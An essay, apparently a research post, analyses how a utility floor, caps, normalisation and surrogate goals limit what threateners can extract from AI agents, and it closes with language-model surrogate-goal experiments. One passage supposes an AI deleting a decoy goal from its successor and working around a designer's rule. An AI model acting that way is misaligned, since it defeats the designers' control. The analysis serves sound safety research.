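In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) examines the case for each side and questions whether we should always compare options person by person. In one of his examples, humanity must flee the Earth and can build only one of two spacecraft. The first will work only if one theory is true, and the second only if an equally likely rival theory is true. On the first theory, the universe is full of other civilisations, and on the second, we are probably alone. The choice makes no difference to anybody's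 own prospects, but Tarsney thinks it reasonable to prefer the second craft because it makes a universe without intelligent life less likely. He concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes to tiny probabilities, from fairly fanatical to fairly anti-fanatical. If so, designers could give an agent a floor for practical reasons without making it irrational.

Others find it unsatisfying to answer the mugger by changing what the agent wants. Decision theory is supposed to tell agents how to pursue whatever goals they have, and an agent with unbounded utility still needs to know what to do. I think this is a fair objection to bounded utility as a solution to the philosophical puzzle, but it matters less to a designer, who has to choose a utility function anyway.

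### Where to put the floor

A designer could set *D* by deciding which threats the agent should ignore. If it should never pay $10 to a threatener with a credibility below one in a million, *D* can be at most $10 million. But nothing in decision theory makes one in a million the right threshold, and the agent will also refuse to spend $10 to prevent any natural disaster less likely than that.

A commenter on the 2010 forum post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* proposed a related rule, that the probability of an event multiplied by its utility must stay below some limit. For a threat, this rule directly caps *qH*, and therefore how much the agent will pay. Another commenter asked what the limit should be. A limit worth 20 happy years of life would let muggers take nearly everything a person has, but with a much lower limit the person might not bother to save for retirement. The second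 commenter still thought that a bounded utility function was the simplest solution and that the main question was what kind of bound is best.

### When the disaster might happen anyway

So far the agent has known what it would get if nobody threatened it. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that real decisions usually make small changes to a risk that already exists. Nobody can choose between certain extinction and certain survival, but a policy might slightly reduce the chance of extinction. Bounded agents can care a great deal about such small changes. If humanity will probably survive and have a wonderful future, the world is probably close to the utility ceiling already, so saving one more life would add very little utility. A bounded agent may therefore prefer a minute reduction in the risk of extinction to saving that life.

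Something similar happens with a floor alone. Suppose the agent with *D* at 1,000,000 believes there is a 99 per cent chance of a disaster that will take it to its floor whatever it does. Paying $10 lowers its utility only if the disaster doesn't happen, because at the floor it has nothing more to lose. The expected loss from paying is therefore 0.1 instead of 10. A threat to make the disaster slightly more likely now works at a credibility of one in 10 million instead of one in 100,000. An agent with linear utility and no floor would still need one in 100,000 for the same threatened loss. So a floor can make an agent more willing to pay for tiny changes in probability if it already expects to reach that floor.

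We might want an agent that never gives up much for a tiny change in risk, however bad the disaster. Suppose it always refuses to spend $10 to avoid an additional one-in-100,000 risk. If it faces 100,000 such choices about the same disaster, the disaster becomes certain, though the agent could have prevented it for $1 million. This is a mistake if the disaster is worse than losing $1 million. Tarsney proves more generally that if there is always a worse outcome, and the agent always prefers better outcomes to worse ones, then refusing all such trades makes its preferences cyclic. Truncation could avoid this result by making the agent indifferent between very bad outcomes, but Tarsney doesn't find that plausible.

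### Disbelieving the mugger

Perhaps the agent should have answered the mugger by disputing the probability of his claim, leaving its own utilities alone. A reader of Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely, since the stranger might just as well kill the people because he got the money. In that case *q*, the difference that refusing makes to the probability of the deaths, would be zero. Another reader replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Without a floor, even a tiny difference between the two probabilities is enough to make the agent pay if the threat is sufficiently large. With *D* at 1,000,000 and a demand of $10, the agent refuses as long as the two probabilities are within one in 100,000 of each other.

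The philosopher Peter Baumann (not the Tobias Baumann cited earlier) suggested that the mugger should become less believable as he promises more. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that this doesn't follow if he would use the same magic to deliver any amount. If we grant that he might have that magic, a promise of a quadrillion days may be hardly less believable than a promise of a thousand. A commenter replied that a person is less likely to deliver quadrillions of years of life than to do a card trick, so we should lower our estimate when we hear what he promises.

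To rule out every mugging, the probability of harming *N* people would have to fall at least as fast as 1/*N*. One commenter proposed building such a rule into the agent's initial beliefs, but the agent could then never come to believe some true claims. Suppose the stranger opens a portal and takes the agent on a tour of other dimensions, an experience that takes a trillion bits to record. If a hallucination were equally likely to produce any experience of that length, the tour would favour the stranger's story over hallucination by a factor of at most 2 to the power of a trillion. That factor has about 300 billion digits. A tower of four threes has 3.6 trillion digits, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. An agent that initially gave the stranger's story a probability of 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3 would therefore still favour hallucination, unless it had initially thought hallucination almost as unlikely. A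 floor on utility makes the agent refuse without limiting what it can learn.

Another option is to ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in 100,000. This stops the stranger, but if the agent's utility has no floor, a threat just above the cut-off, with a credibility of 1.1 in 100,000, can still extract everything the agent has. The agent with *D* at 1,000,000 would pay at most $11 to avoid the same threat. A simple cut-off also depends on how we describe the possibilities. We could divide a one-in-50,000 risk of shipwreck into a thousand kinds of shipwreck, each with a probability of one in 50 million, and the agent would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas describe a version that avoids this problem by ignoring the most extreme results at either end of a prospect, but it still has a sharp boundary.

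A floor and moderate scepticism together limit a threatener more than either does alone. Suppose harming one person costs the agent one unit, and a threat to harm *N* people has a credibility of 1/(1,000 × √*N*), so that a threat a hundred times as large is ten times less believable. The threatener can then extract *N* times this credibility, or √*N*/1,000 units. With no floor, he gets 10 units by threatening 100 million people, and can get as much as he likes by threatening more. With a floor at *D* = 1,000,000, he gains nothing by threatening more than a million people. His credibility at that size is one in a million, so he can get at most 1 unit. If a threat of that size had a credibility of one in 10,000, he could get 100 units from the same agent.

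## How much can a credible threat take from an agent with bounded utility?

A floor stops a mugger because he can extract at most *qD* and his credibility is tiny. But suppose a more credible threatener can bring about the agent's worst possible outcome, and refusing him raises the probability of that outcome by 90 percentage points. Under the payment rule, the agent will accept any loss of up to 0.9 × *D*, or 90 per cent of everything it could lose, and this limit rises to 99 per cent if the threat's credibility is 99 per cent.

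Moving the floor doesn't change these shares. If *D* is 100, the agent gives up 90 units and keeps 10. If *D* is a million, it gives up 900,000 and keeps 100,000. If the threat is certain, the agent prefers every outcome above its floor to refusing, so the threatener can demand anything that leaves it slightly better off than in its worst outcome.

The threatener does need to know which outcome the agent ranks worst. The Arbital page *Separation from hyperexistential risk* considers an AI system that contains an explicit representation of everything humans value. If such a system is open to extortion, its utility function identifies the worst outcome, which is the most effective threat against it. A lower bound on the function doesn't remove this outcome as a target.

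### The same loss in money

Ninety per cent of *D* may be more than the agent has to give. Suppose an agent holds $500 and values every dollar equally down to its floor. It also cares about things it cannot hand over, such as the lives of a ship's crew, so *D* can be much larger than 500. We call everything the agent could hand over or do for the threatener its endowment, *E*, which for now is just the $500. The agent will not give more than *qD* and cannot give more than *E*, so the most a threatener can get is the smaller of the two. The table shows this maximum for a credibility of 90 per cent.

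| Distance to the floor (*D*), in dollars | Most the agent is willing to pay | Most the threatener can get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | $900,000 | $500 |
| 1,000 | $900 | $500 |
| 100 | $90 | $90 |

Cutting *D* from 1,000,000 to 1,000 removes 99.9 per cent of what the agent could lose, but it saves no money. A floor helps only if it brings *D* below *E*/*q*, which is about $556 here. Against a threat with 10 per cent credibility, that threshold rises to $5,000, so a floor that limits *D* to 1,000 would cut the loss from $500 to $100.

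The floor at 100 does protect most of the money, but only because the agent now cares less about the crew and everything else in its charge than about its $500. It would refuse to spend $91 to remove a 90 per cent risk to all of them. (If the threat is certain, even this floor fails. Paying $100 already takes the agent to its floor, so it is indifferent between refusing and handing over all $500.)

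As threats become more credible, squashing protects the agent less well than truncation does. The next table uses the shipping company example again, where *v* is the change in assets in thousands of dollars and the hacker threatens to destroy $1 million of cargo.

| Credibility | Most he can get with linear utility | With utility truncated at −100 | With tanh(*v*/100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
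| 5% | $50,000 | $5,000 | $5,004 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $90,000 | $147,200 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $99,000 | $264,700 |
| 99.9% | $999,000 | $99,900 | $380,000 |

The two bounded agents are almost equally hard to extort when the hacker has a 5 per cent chance of acting, but at 99.9 per cent the squashed agent pays nearly four times as much as the truncated one. Once the squashed agent has agreed to pay a few hundred thousand dollars, it is on the flat part of its utility curve, where losing another thousand reduces its utility very little. If the hacker is certain to act, the squashed agent will pay the full $1 million, as an agent with linear utility would.

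### Ransomware

Highly credible threats are common in computer crime. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the criminals demand payment for the key. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) applies Selten's kidnapping game to these attacks, with the files as the hostage. If the encryption is sound, a victim without a backup who refuses to pay is certain to lose the files, while a victim who pays loses them only if the criminals don't return them. The threat's credibility, *q*, is the difference between these two probabilities of loss, which equals the probability that the criminals return the files after payment.

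Criminals therefore profit from being reliable. Cartwright and colleagues report that the criminals behind some ransomware strains, such as CryptoWall, became known for returning files, and that the University of Calgary paid $20,000 and got its files back. Still, many victims refuse to pay, and estimates of the share who paid in the case of an earlier strain, CryptoLocker, range from 2 to 40 per cent.

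In their model, the victim's loss *W* is the amount it is willing to pay for the files, which is close to zero after a recent backup. Suppose a firm has files worth $50,000 and the criminals keep their word 90 per cent of the time. Without a backup, the firm will pay up to $45,000. If a backup restores everything except the last day's work, worth $2,000, it will pay up to $1,800. Truncating the firm's utility at a loss of $2,000 would also lower the limit to $1,800 without a backup, but the firm would lose files worth $50,000 if it refused to pay.

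### Having less to hand over

A potential victim can also reduce *E*. Baumann suggests in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* that people could build up resources that are useless to extortionists. If Bob had a PhD instead of money, and Alice had a button that annulled the PhD and erased his memory of it, she would have no reason to threaten him, because he would have nothing she wanted. Losing the PhD might be terrible for Bob, so *D* could be very large, but *E* would be zero.

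That is a little too optimistic about the PhD, since Alice could demand that Bob use his knowledge on her behalf. Similarly, the most valuable thing a threatener could get from an AI system may be the work it can do. If the owners of the shipping company limited their agent's spending to $20,000, a hacker could get no more than that in money, whatever the agent's utility function, but he could still demand that it do work for him.

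*Factors of extortion scenarios* considers dividing the endowment among several agents with the same values. If five agents hold $100 each, a threat against one of them can bring in at most $100. To get all $500, the threatener has to extort all five, and each may refuse in the hope that the others will pay enough to satisfy him. Baumann is unsure whether splitting up would work and thinks joining together might be better.

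### Demands that cost the agent nothing

When Alice asks for only $10, Bob's critical risk is 10/10,000, or 0.1 per cent, and Baumann expects that Bob might well pay. In the extreme case, the demand doesn't go against the victim's utility function at all. A reader of *Change utility, reduce extortion* pointed out that a friendly system would then have little reason to refuse a hostile one.

Suppose the shipping company's agent has a copy of another firm's delivery schedule. A hacker wants it so he can rob that firm, and threatens to destroy $1 million of the shipping company's cargo unless the agent sends it. The agent cares only about its own company's assets, and sending the file uses a cent's worth of electricity. With linear utility, its critical risk is one in 100 million. With utility truncated at −100, it is one in 10 million. The floor makes the agent ten times as hard to persuade,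 but anybody with a remotely believable threat will still get the schedule. If sending it costs nothing, *C*/*H* is zero for every *H* above zero, so a floor makes no difference as long as the agent still has something to lose.

The hacker's leverage is small when measured in the agent's utility but may be enormous when measured in goods, because the agent's utility function leaves out the people the leak would harm. To protect them, the owners have to make the agent care about the leak. If the owners count the leak as a loss of $50,000, the floor helps a great deal, because truncation at −100 raises the critical risk to 50 per cent, from 5 per cent with linear utility.

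Counting the leak as a loss of $500,000 raises the truncated agent's critical risk to 100 per cent, because leaking then takes the agent to its floor. However large a loss the owners assign to the leak, the truncated agent can never regard it as worse than the threatened harm, because the same floor limits both losses. An agent that would refuse even when the threat is certain to be carried out needs a limit on the threatened harm that doesn't also apply to the loss from meeting the demand.

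### Capping one term of a sum

Suppose the agent's utility is *V* + *W*. *V* is the change in the company's assets in thousands of dollars, with no floor. *W* measures damage to a coral reef of 1,000 hectares, and the agent counts each hectare destroyed as a $1,000 loss. A hacker threatens to steer tankers onto the reef and destroy all of it. If the threat is 90 per cent credible, he can get up to $900,000.

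The owners now cap the loss in *W* at *K* = 100, so the agent treats damage beyond 100 hectares as no worse than damage to 100. Threats against the reef can extract at most *qK*, or $90,000. If the owners also count leaking the schedule as a loss of $500,000 in *V*, even a certain threat against the reef cannot obtain the schedule.

But the hacker may switch to *V*. If he can also destroy $1 million of cargo, and that threat is 90 per cent credible too, he gets his $900,000 after all. By threatening both the reef and the cargo, he can get $990,000. If his threat against the cargo is only 5 per cent credible, it is worth $50,000 to him, so he does better to threaten the reef for $90,000. How much the cap saves therefore depends on what other threats he can make. Baumann warns that when an agent's decoy goal has a limited value, a threatener who wants higher stakes may similarly add the original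 goal to his threat, which is a reason to leave the decoy unbounded.

So whether a cap of 100 is high or low depends on what you compare it with. An agent with this cap would give up $100,000 to save the reef from certain destruction, which is little compared with $1 million of cargo but a lot for a company with assets of $150,000.

Rescaling *V* + *W* as a whole would not change the $90,000 limit on threats against the reef. Multiplying only *W* by ten would raise the limit to $900,000, because the agent would then give up ten times as much money to save a hectare.

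A designer could make this change by accident. Decision analysts often score each attribute of an option on a scale from the worst to the best outcome available, then multiply the score by a weight. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* explains that the weights should depend on the range of outcomes. If the reef's score runs from 0 for total destruction to 1 for no damage, its weight should be 1,000. If the owners cap the damage at 100 hectares and rescale the score to run from 0 to 1 again, the weight should fall to 100. If they leave it at 1,000, losing 100 hectares lowers the agent's utility as much as losing the entire reef did before. The hacker can then extract $900,000 again by threatening only a tenth of the reef.

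People are prone to this mistake. In the experiments in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, people adjusted their weights by less than the theory requires when an attribute's range changed. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights*, people who directly rated each attribute's importance gave weights that did not change with the range.

### A bounded goal with an unbounded penalty

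One proposed design for AI systems deliberately bounds one term and leaves the other free. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted to stop a powerful system with a simple goal, such as filtering spam, from pursuing it by drastic means, such as shutting down the internet. They give the system the utility function

*U* = *u* − *μR*.

Here *u* measures success at the goal, *R* penalizes impact on the world, and *μ* weights that penalty. They define impact by comparing the world in which the system is running with the world in which it never successfully turned on. They bound *u* and want a score near its maximum to be fairly easy to reach, so that the system cannot justify a huge impact by a huge gain. They leave *R* unbounded, so *U* is bounded above but not below.

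The design is meant to prevent side effects, but we can apply the payment rule to it. Suppose *u* runs from 0 to 1, *μ* is 0.01, and the system has almost fully achieved its goal. A 90 per cent credible threat to ruin that work can get the system to accept up to 0.9/0.01 = 90 extra units of impact. This part of the design is a good defence because the limit holds however much the threatener would like to destroy.

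A threat to increase *R* is more powerful. If the threatener can add 10,000 units of impact with the same credibility, refusing lowers the system's expected utility by 0.01 × 9,000 = 90 units. To avoid that loss, the system would abandon its goal completely, losing 1 unit of utility, and also accept up to 8,900 units of impact.

Such a threat might be hard to make, because *R* counts only differences that result from the system being on. A disaster that the threatener would have caused anyway adds nothing to it. But Armstrong and Levinstein note that people might report and discuss the mere fact that the system had done something, which could affect the future of AI, economic policy and philosophy. Somebody who discovered the system could threaten to publicise it. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend running the system in a sealed box so that nobody outside can see whether it is active, which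 would also make it harder for a threatener to find out.

The choice of *μ* matters in the same way as the weight on the reef. If *μ* falls from 0.01 to 0.001, a threat against the goal can induce 900 units of impact instead of 90. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a very large *μ*, at which the system does nothing, and lowering it until the system starts to make progress. They doubt that this is safe, because a single step might take the system from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

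Whether *U* lacks a floor depends on how the designers measure impact. In one version, they describe the world by billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. *R* is then the largest difference that turning the system on makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. A difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so this version of *R* has a maximum, although Armstrong and Levinstein describe the penalty as unbounded. A threat against *R* could then lower *U* by at most a hundredth of the goal's value if *μ* is 0.01, but by up to a hundred times the goal's value if *μ* is 100.

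### Adding utilities across people and moral theories

Some systems might have to add utilities that don't share a unit, for example because they serve several people, or because they are unsure which moral theory is right and weight each one by its probability. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that if a function *f* represents a theory, so do 0.1*f* and 0.01*f*. But in a sum, each of these steps cuts the theory's influence to a tenth, and after enough steps it has practically none. So we need to put the functions on a common scale before adding them, which is called normalisation.

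Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue against scaling bounded functions so that every theory's worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. In their example, Sophie gives 99 per cent probability to a bounded form of utilitarianism and 1 per cent to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. The utilitarian theory's value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to Sophie's door, and she can save her family by lying.

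Suppose there are four people in the family, and each life counts as one unit on a scale from −10 billion to 10 billion. Saving them is worth one five-billionth of the utilitarian range, while lying is worse than telling the truth by the whole range of the other theory. Sophie should tell the truth, even if she gives that theory a probability of only 0.000001 per cent.

The position of the bound matters a great deal here. If utilitarian value ran only from −1 million to 1 million, saving the family would be worth 10,000 times as large a share of the range, and at 0.000001 per cent Sophie should lie. Tightening a theory's bounds and then rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 gives it more influence over everyday choices. Likewise, if a system truncated one owner's losses at a tenth of their former maximum and then restored the scale, each of that owner's remaining dollars would count ten times as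 much as before. An extortionist who threatened those dollars could get ten times as much of the other owners' money.

Normalisation can also protect a group. Suppose one member minds every loss a thousand times as much as the others do (philosophers call such a person a utility monster). A system that maximises the plain sum of utilities will sacrifice a great deal of everyone else's welfare to protect that person, so their interests are an excellent target for threats. Putting everyone's utility on the same range removes the advantage of targeting them.

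Armstrong, who worked on the same project, suspects that scaling by the best and worst outcomes opens a system up to extortion. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he says it isn't clear why the worst outcome should matter to the scale, and he prefers to use the distance between the result of a random policy and the best result the agent could achieve. But he defines the worst outcome as the expected result of the agent's worst policy, so a terrible outcome has little effect on the scale if no policy makes it likely. He also found that scaling by the best and worst outcomes has the best formal properties of the methods he compared.

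Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour equalising the variance, a measure of how widely a theory's values are spread over all the options. They start from the idea that equally probable theories should have an equal say. A theory that values all options alike has no say, so they measure a theory's say by its distance from such a theory. Equal say then requires equal variance under the ordinary geometrical notion of distance, but equal ranges under another. They also support variance with an argument based on voting power. Armstrong objects that the variance can change when we distinguish between situations that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal.

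A bound still has an effect if we equalise variances, but a smaller one than if we equalise ranges. Suppose a theory gives half of 9,998 options a value of 1 and the other half −1, and gives two extreme options 100 and −100. If a bound reduces the extremes to 10 and −10, the range shrinks to a tenth, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) falls only from 1.73 to 1.01. The difference between an option worth 1 and one worth −1 therefore counts for ten times as much if we equalise ranges, and 1.7 times as much if we equalise variances.

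## What does a lower bound do to the threatener's costs and to the harm threatened?

Carrying out a threat usually costs the threatener something, and a lower bound on the victim's utility can reduce that cost. Suppose the hacker spends $1 for every $20 of cargo he destroys. Destroying $1 million of cargo would cost him $50,000. At 90 per cent credibility, he can get up to $900,000 from an agent with linear utility and $90,000 from one with utility truncated at a loss of $100,000. But against the truncated agent he only needs to threaten $100,000 of cargo, which would cost him $5,000 to destroy.

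In both cases he can get $18 for every dollar it would cost him to carry out the threat. In general the ratio is *qH* divided by *H*/20, or 20*q*, whatever the size of *H*. This is Baumann's *r*₁ for the largest demand the agent will meet. He bears the cost only when a victim refuses. If he makes the same threat to many companies and attacks 90 per cent of those that refuse, one payment covers his costs for twenty refusals, with or without the floor.

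The floor can still ruin his business if he has other expenses. Suppose he must first spend $100,000 on breaking into the company's systems.

| | Linear utility | Utility truncated at −100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cargo he threatens | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of destroying it | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Most he can get | $900,000 | $90,000 |
| Most he can get per dollar of that cost | $18 | $18 |
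| Profit after the break-in, if the agent pays the most it will | $800,000 | −$10,000 |

So a floor at a distance *D* deters him if his fixed cost is more than *qD*, here $90,000, but less than he could have got without the floor. If the break-in cost $50,000, he would still make $40,000 from the truncated agent. If it cost $1 million, he would leave the company alone even without the floor.

He may be able to spread the fixed cost. If he can use one piece of software to break into a hundred companies, the cost per company is only $1,000, and the floor no longer deters him. But his time is limited. If he can attack only one company a month and others would pay $900,000, he will attack one of those instead of the owners' company.

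The cost of the harm may not be proportional to its size either. If each further container is harder to reach, the cost might grow with the square of the damage. Destroying $1 million of cargo would still cost $50,000, but destroying $100,000 would cost only $500, so the floor would raise his return from $18 to $180 per dollar spent. If instead he has to buy a $45,000 boat before he can destroy anything, and then spend half a cent per dollar of damage, the floor lowers his return to about $2 per dollar spent.

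### Cheaper threats are easier to believe

Ellsberg observed that a threat is inherently implausible because it is costly, or even irrational, to carry out. In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) concluded that threateners who cannot bind themselves cannot extract money if carrying out the threat would cost them anything. On this view, a floor that lowers the cost from $50,000 to $5,000 makes no difference. If carrying out the threat would benefit the threatener, success depends on whether they could repeat it after a payment.

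The victim may not know which case it is in. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who might gain from carrying out the threat, for example because it helps their reputation. Only the threatener knows how much they would gain. The victim pays if the demand is less than the harm multiplied by the probability that the threatener would gain. This is our payment rule with *q* as that probability.

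Suppose the agent thinks the hacker's benefit from an attack, before costs, is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $100,000. A threat to destroy $1 million of cargo costs $50,000 to carry out, so its credibility is 50 per cent and it can extract $500,000. Without a floor, this is the hacker's best threat. Threatening $500,000 of cargo would get him only $375,000. Threatening $1.5 million would get him the same amount, because the agent would find the larger threat harder to believe. The example fits Baumann's expectation in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* that the cost of large threats would stop threateners from making them arbitrarily big.

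With utility truncated at −100, the hacker threatens $100,000 of cargo at a cost of $5,000. His credibility rises to 95 per cent, so he can get $95,000. The floor reduces the harm he threatens by 90 per cent and his leverage by 81 per cent. It cannot increase his leverage, because he could have threatened $100,000 of cargo without it.

### When a floor limits the damage

A threatener gains nothing by threatening to push an agent's utility below its floor, as Armstrong argued in *Change utility, reduce extortion*. A floor could therefore limit the damage even where the threatener extracts just as much as before. Suppose a hacker threatens a hundred companies, each able to pay no more than $50,000. If his threats are 90 per cent credible, he can get the full amount from a company whether or not the agent's utility has a floor at −100. If five companies refuse, he collects $4.75 million from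 the rest either way. But if he attacks the five, they lose $5 million of cargo without the floor and $500,000 with it.

This assumes that without the floor he would threaten $1 million of cargo to get $50,000. At 90 per cent credibility, a threat to about $56,000 of cargo would be enough and would cost him less to carry out. If he knew this and could choose the amount, the floor would change nothing. The floor limits the damage when he threatens more than he needs to, perhaps because he can only sink whole ships or doesn't know how credible he is.

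The floor may also lead more companies to refuse, since it raises the critical risk for a $50,000 demand from 5 to 50 per cent. If more than fifty of the hundred refuse, instead of five, the total damage is greater than without the floor.

The hacker also has to know about the floor, because a secret one can increase the damage. If he thinks the agent's utility is linear and the company has enough money, he will demand $900,000 and threaten to destroy $1 million of cargo. The truncated agent will refuse, and he may then destroy all of it.

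Even a hacker who knows about the floor may do far more harm than he needs to. Suppose he can sink a ship carrying $1 million of cargo for $2,000 by opening its valves remotely, while destroying exactly $100,000 of cargo would cost him $5,000. To the truncated agent the two threats are equally bad, so he will choose the ship. The floor gives him no reason to threaten more than $100,000 of harm, but no reason to threaten less than $1 million either. It is also cheap to reach, which makes his threat easier to believe. In the example with an uncertain benefit, a cost of $2,000 gives him 98 per cent credibility. (Armstrong's second function, with its upward jump just below the cut-off, would give him a reason to stop at the cut-off.)

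Once the agent is at its floor, it will not try to reduce the damage. Suppose the hacker has opened the valves, and a salvage crew offers to save $800,000 of the cargo for $1,000. The owners would accept, but the agent is at its floor whether the company loses $1 million or $201,000, so it doesn't care whether the crew comes. An AI system responsible for people's lives might likewise be indifferent between a catastrophe and something much worse.

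### The worst outcome as a target

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital page on this subject uses the term "hyperexistential risk" for the danger that an AI system brings about an outcome worse than everyone's death. If designers built a system to maximise *V*, an exact description of what humans value, a single error that reversed the sign would make it maximise −*V* and so seek the worst outcome humans could imagine. As noted earlier, that outcome would also be an extortionist's most effective threat.

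Yudkowsky accepts that any system powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it. Similarly, he says, a calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17 is close to one that gives −34, and all we can do is try to prevent that error. But fates worse than death are a much narrower target than death, so he thinks designers can stay well away from them.

One apparent solution is to add a decoy term *W* to the system's utility, giving *U* = *V* + *W*, where *W* makes some harmless event the worst possible outcome. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a particular long number on it. If the sign of the utility function flips, the system fills the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. An extortionist would threaten to write the number instead of threatening people.

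Yudkowsky argues that the decoy would not last. The system would realise that nobody would write the number if *W* did not make it matter, so the best protection would be to leave *W* out of its successor's utility function. Threats would then target *V* again. He suggests choosing an event that would happen occasionally anyway, so that the system has a reason to keep caring about it. The weight on *W* must then be small enough that the system spends only a little effort preventing the event.

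In the comments on his post about surrogate goals, Baumann thought that deleting the decoy might provoke threateners to punish the system for improving its bargaining position unfairly, and that a rule against changing the decoy might be enough to protect it. Yudkowsky replied that the system would look for a way around the rule. It might change how it makes decisions, or even shut itself down to escape the threats. Another commenter proposed a decoy about as hard for a threatener to bring about as the things we most want to avoid, so that the system would shut itself down roughly when our real preferences would also justify it.

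A bounded utility function could also be designed from the start so that its minimum is harmless. Baumann quotes a suggestion by Armstrong in which two excellent outcomes have utilities of 1 and −1, and everything else has a utility of 0. An extortionist who brought about the system's worst outcome would then benefit us. But the system would be indifferent between an ordinary future and human extinction, so it would have no reason to prevent extinction.

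For early systems, Yudkowsky prefers to leave out information that an extortionist could exploit or that a sign error could make dangerous. Such a system would carry out limited tasks and avoid any effect on the world that its operators had not approved, without a description of which effects are worst. If it learned from labelled examples, people could give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label. This would affect threats in much the same way as placing Armstrong's cut-off at extinction. According to Arbital, a simple error might still lead such a system to identify the true minimum.

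One commenter objected that a system that treats death and worse fates alike will not care which of them happens, and would not help a severely ill person who was begging to die. The commenter added that how much this matters depends on how likely such terrible choices are. Another commenter doubted that a system could learn what people value without learning what they dislike. To find out whether somebody values eating a cheeseburger, it has to compare eating one with not eating one, so it learns about good and bad outcomes from the same comparisons. This objection seems weaker against giving all very bad outcomes a single label, which hides only the differences between them.

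### Redirecting the harm instead

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky thought of a similar idea independently. In Baumann's example, the agent comes to care strongly about preventing a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. A threatener can then threaten to make the sphere, and nobody gets hurt if the agent refuses to give in.

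Suppose the shipping company's agent considers such a sphere as bad as losing $1 million of cargo, and making one costs the hacker slightly less than destroying the cargo. At 90 per cent credibility, the two defences compare as follows.

| Defence | Most he can get | His cost if he carries out the threat | Real damage to the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $900,000 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
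| Floor at −100 | $90,000 | $5,000 | $100,000, if he does no more than he needs to |
| Surrogate goal | $900,000 | just under $50,000 | $0 |

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* defines more exactly what it means to leave concessions unchanged. The agent must be as likely to give in to a threat against the surrogate as to an equally credible threat against the original goal that would be slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. The threatener then prefers to threaten the surrogate and has almost no reason to change the demand.

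The hacker may know better than the owners which threat is cheaper for him. If making the sphere is harder than destroying the cargo, he will threaten the cargo instead. The owners can make this less likely by choosing an easier surrogate, but Baumann shows that an easier surrogate weakens the agent's bargaining position. In his version of Nash's bargaining model, the payment is *α*(*T* − *C*)/2, where *α* is the threat's credibility, *T* is the harm and *C* is now the threatener's cost of carrying it out. With *α* at 0.9, each dollar the threatener saves raises the payment by 45 cents.

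The next table shows the results of applying his formulas to the hacker, assuming that the cost of each threat varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of $10,000.

| How much cheaper the surrogate threat is on average | Chance that he threatens the surrogate | Average increase in the payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cheaper | 50% | $2,500 |
| $10,000 | 76% | $5,400 |
| $20,000 | 92% | $9,200 |

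If 4 per cent of threats end in an attack that destroys $1 million of cargo, deflecting them saves the company $20,000, $30,400 and $36,900 per threat in the three cases. These savings are much larger than the extra payments, but if only $100,000 of cargo is at stake, they are a tenth as large and less than the extra payments in all three cases. A surrogate goal is therefore most attractive when the real harm would be very large.

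The hacker must also believe that the agent cares about the sphere. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that we usually learn what agents value by watching what they do. An agent that often acts to protect its cargo obviously cares about the cargo. If an agent never spends anything on preventing spheres, a threatener may conclude that it doesn't care about them, but spending money on this wastes its owners' resources. He suggests building AI systems whose goals anybody can inspect. This would also help show that an agent has a floor, which its everyday behaviour hardly reveals.

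The owners may also be tempted to tell the agent to bargain harder, since they would lose only a platinum sphere if the negotiation failed. A hacker who expected this would go back to threatening the cargo. DiGiovanni therefore looks for conditions under which the agent demands no more than it would have without the surrogate. He also suggests that surrogate goals may work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

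A floor and a surrogate goal can work together. Baumann worried that a threatener might threaten both the sphere and the cargo to raise the stakes. Suppose the owners truncate the loss of cargo at 100, count the sphere as a loss of 110, and never let the total fall below −110. At 90 per cent credibility, threatening the cargo gets the hacker up to $90,000 and threatening the sphere gets him up to $99,000. Threatening both also gets him at most $99,000, so he has no reason to include the cargo. However, this design takes away most of his leverage, which Baumann wanted to avoid because it might provoke punishment. Also, once the sphere exists, the agent is at its floor and no longer cares about the cargo.

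### Tests with language models

In experiments published in April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing threateners from burning their own money. They had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios, which they corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy an entry in its online directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount. The researchers wanted the model to give in to the second threat as often as it had originally given in to the first, and they sampled each answer 20 times to check.

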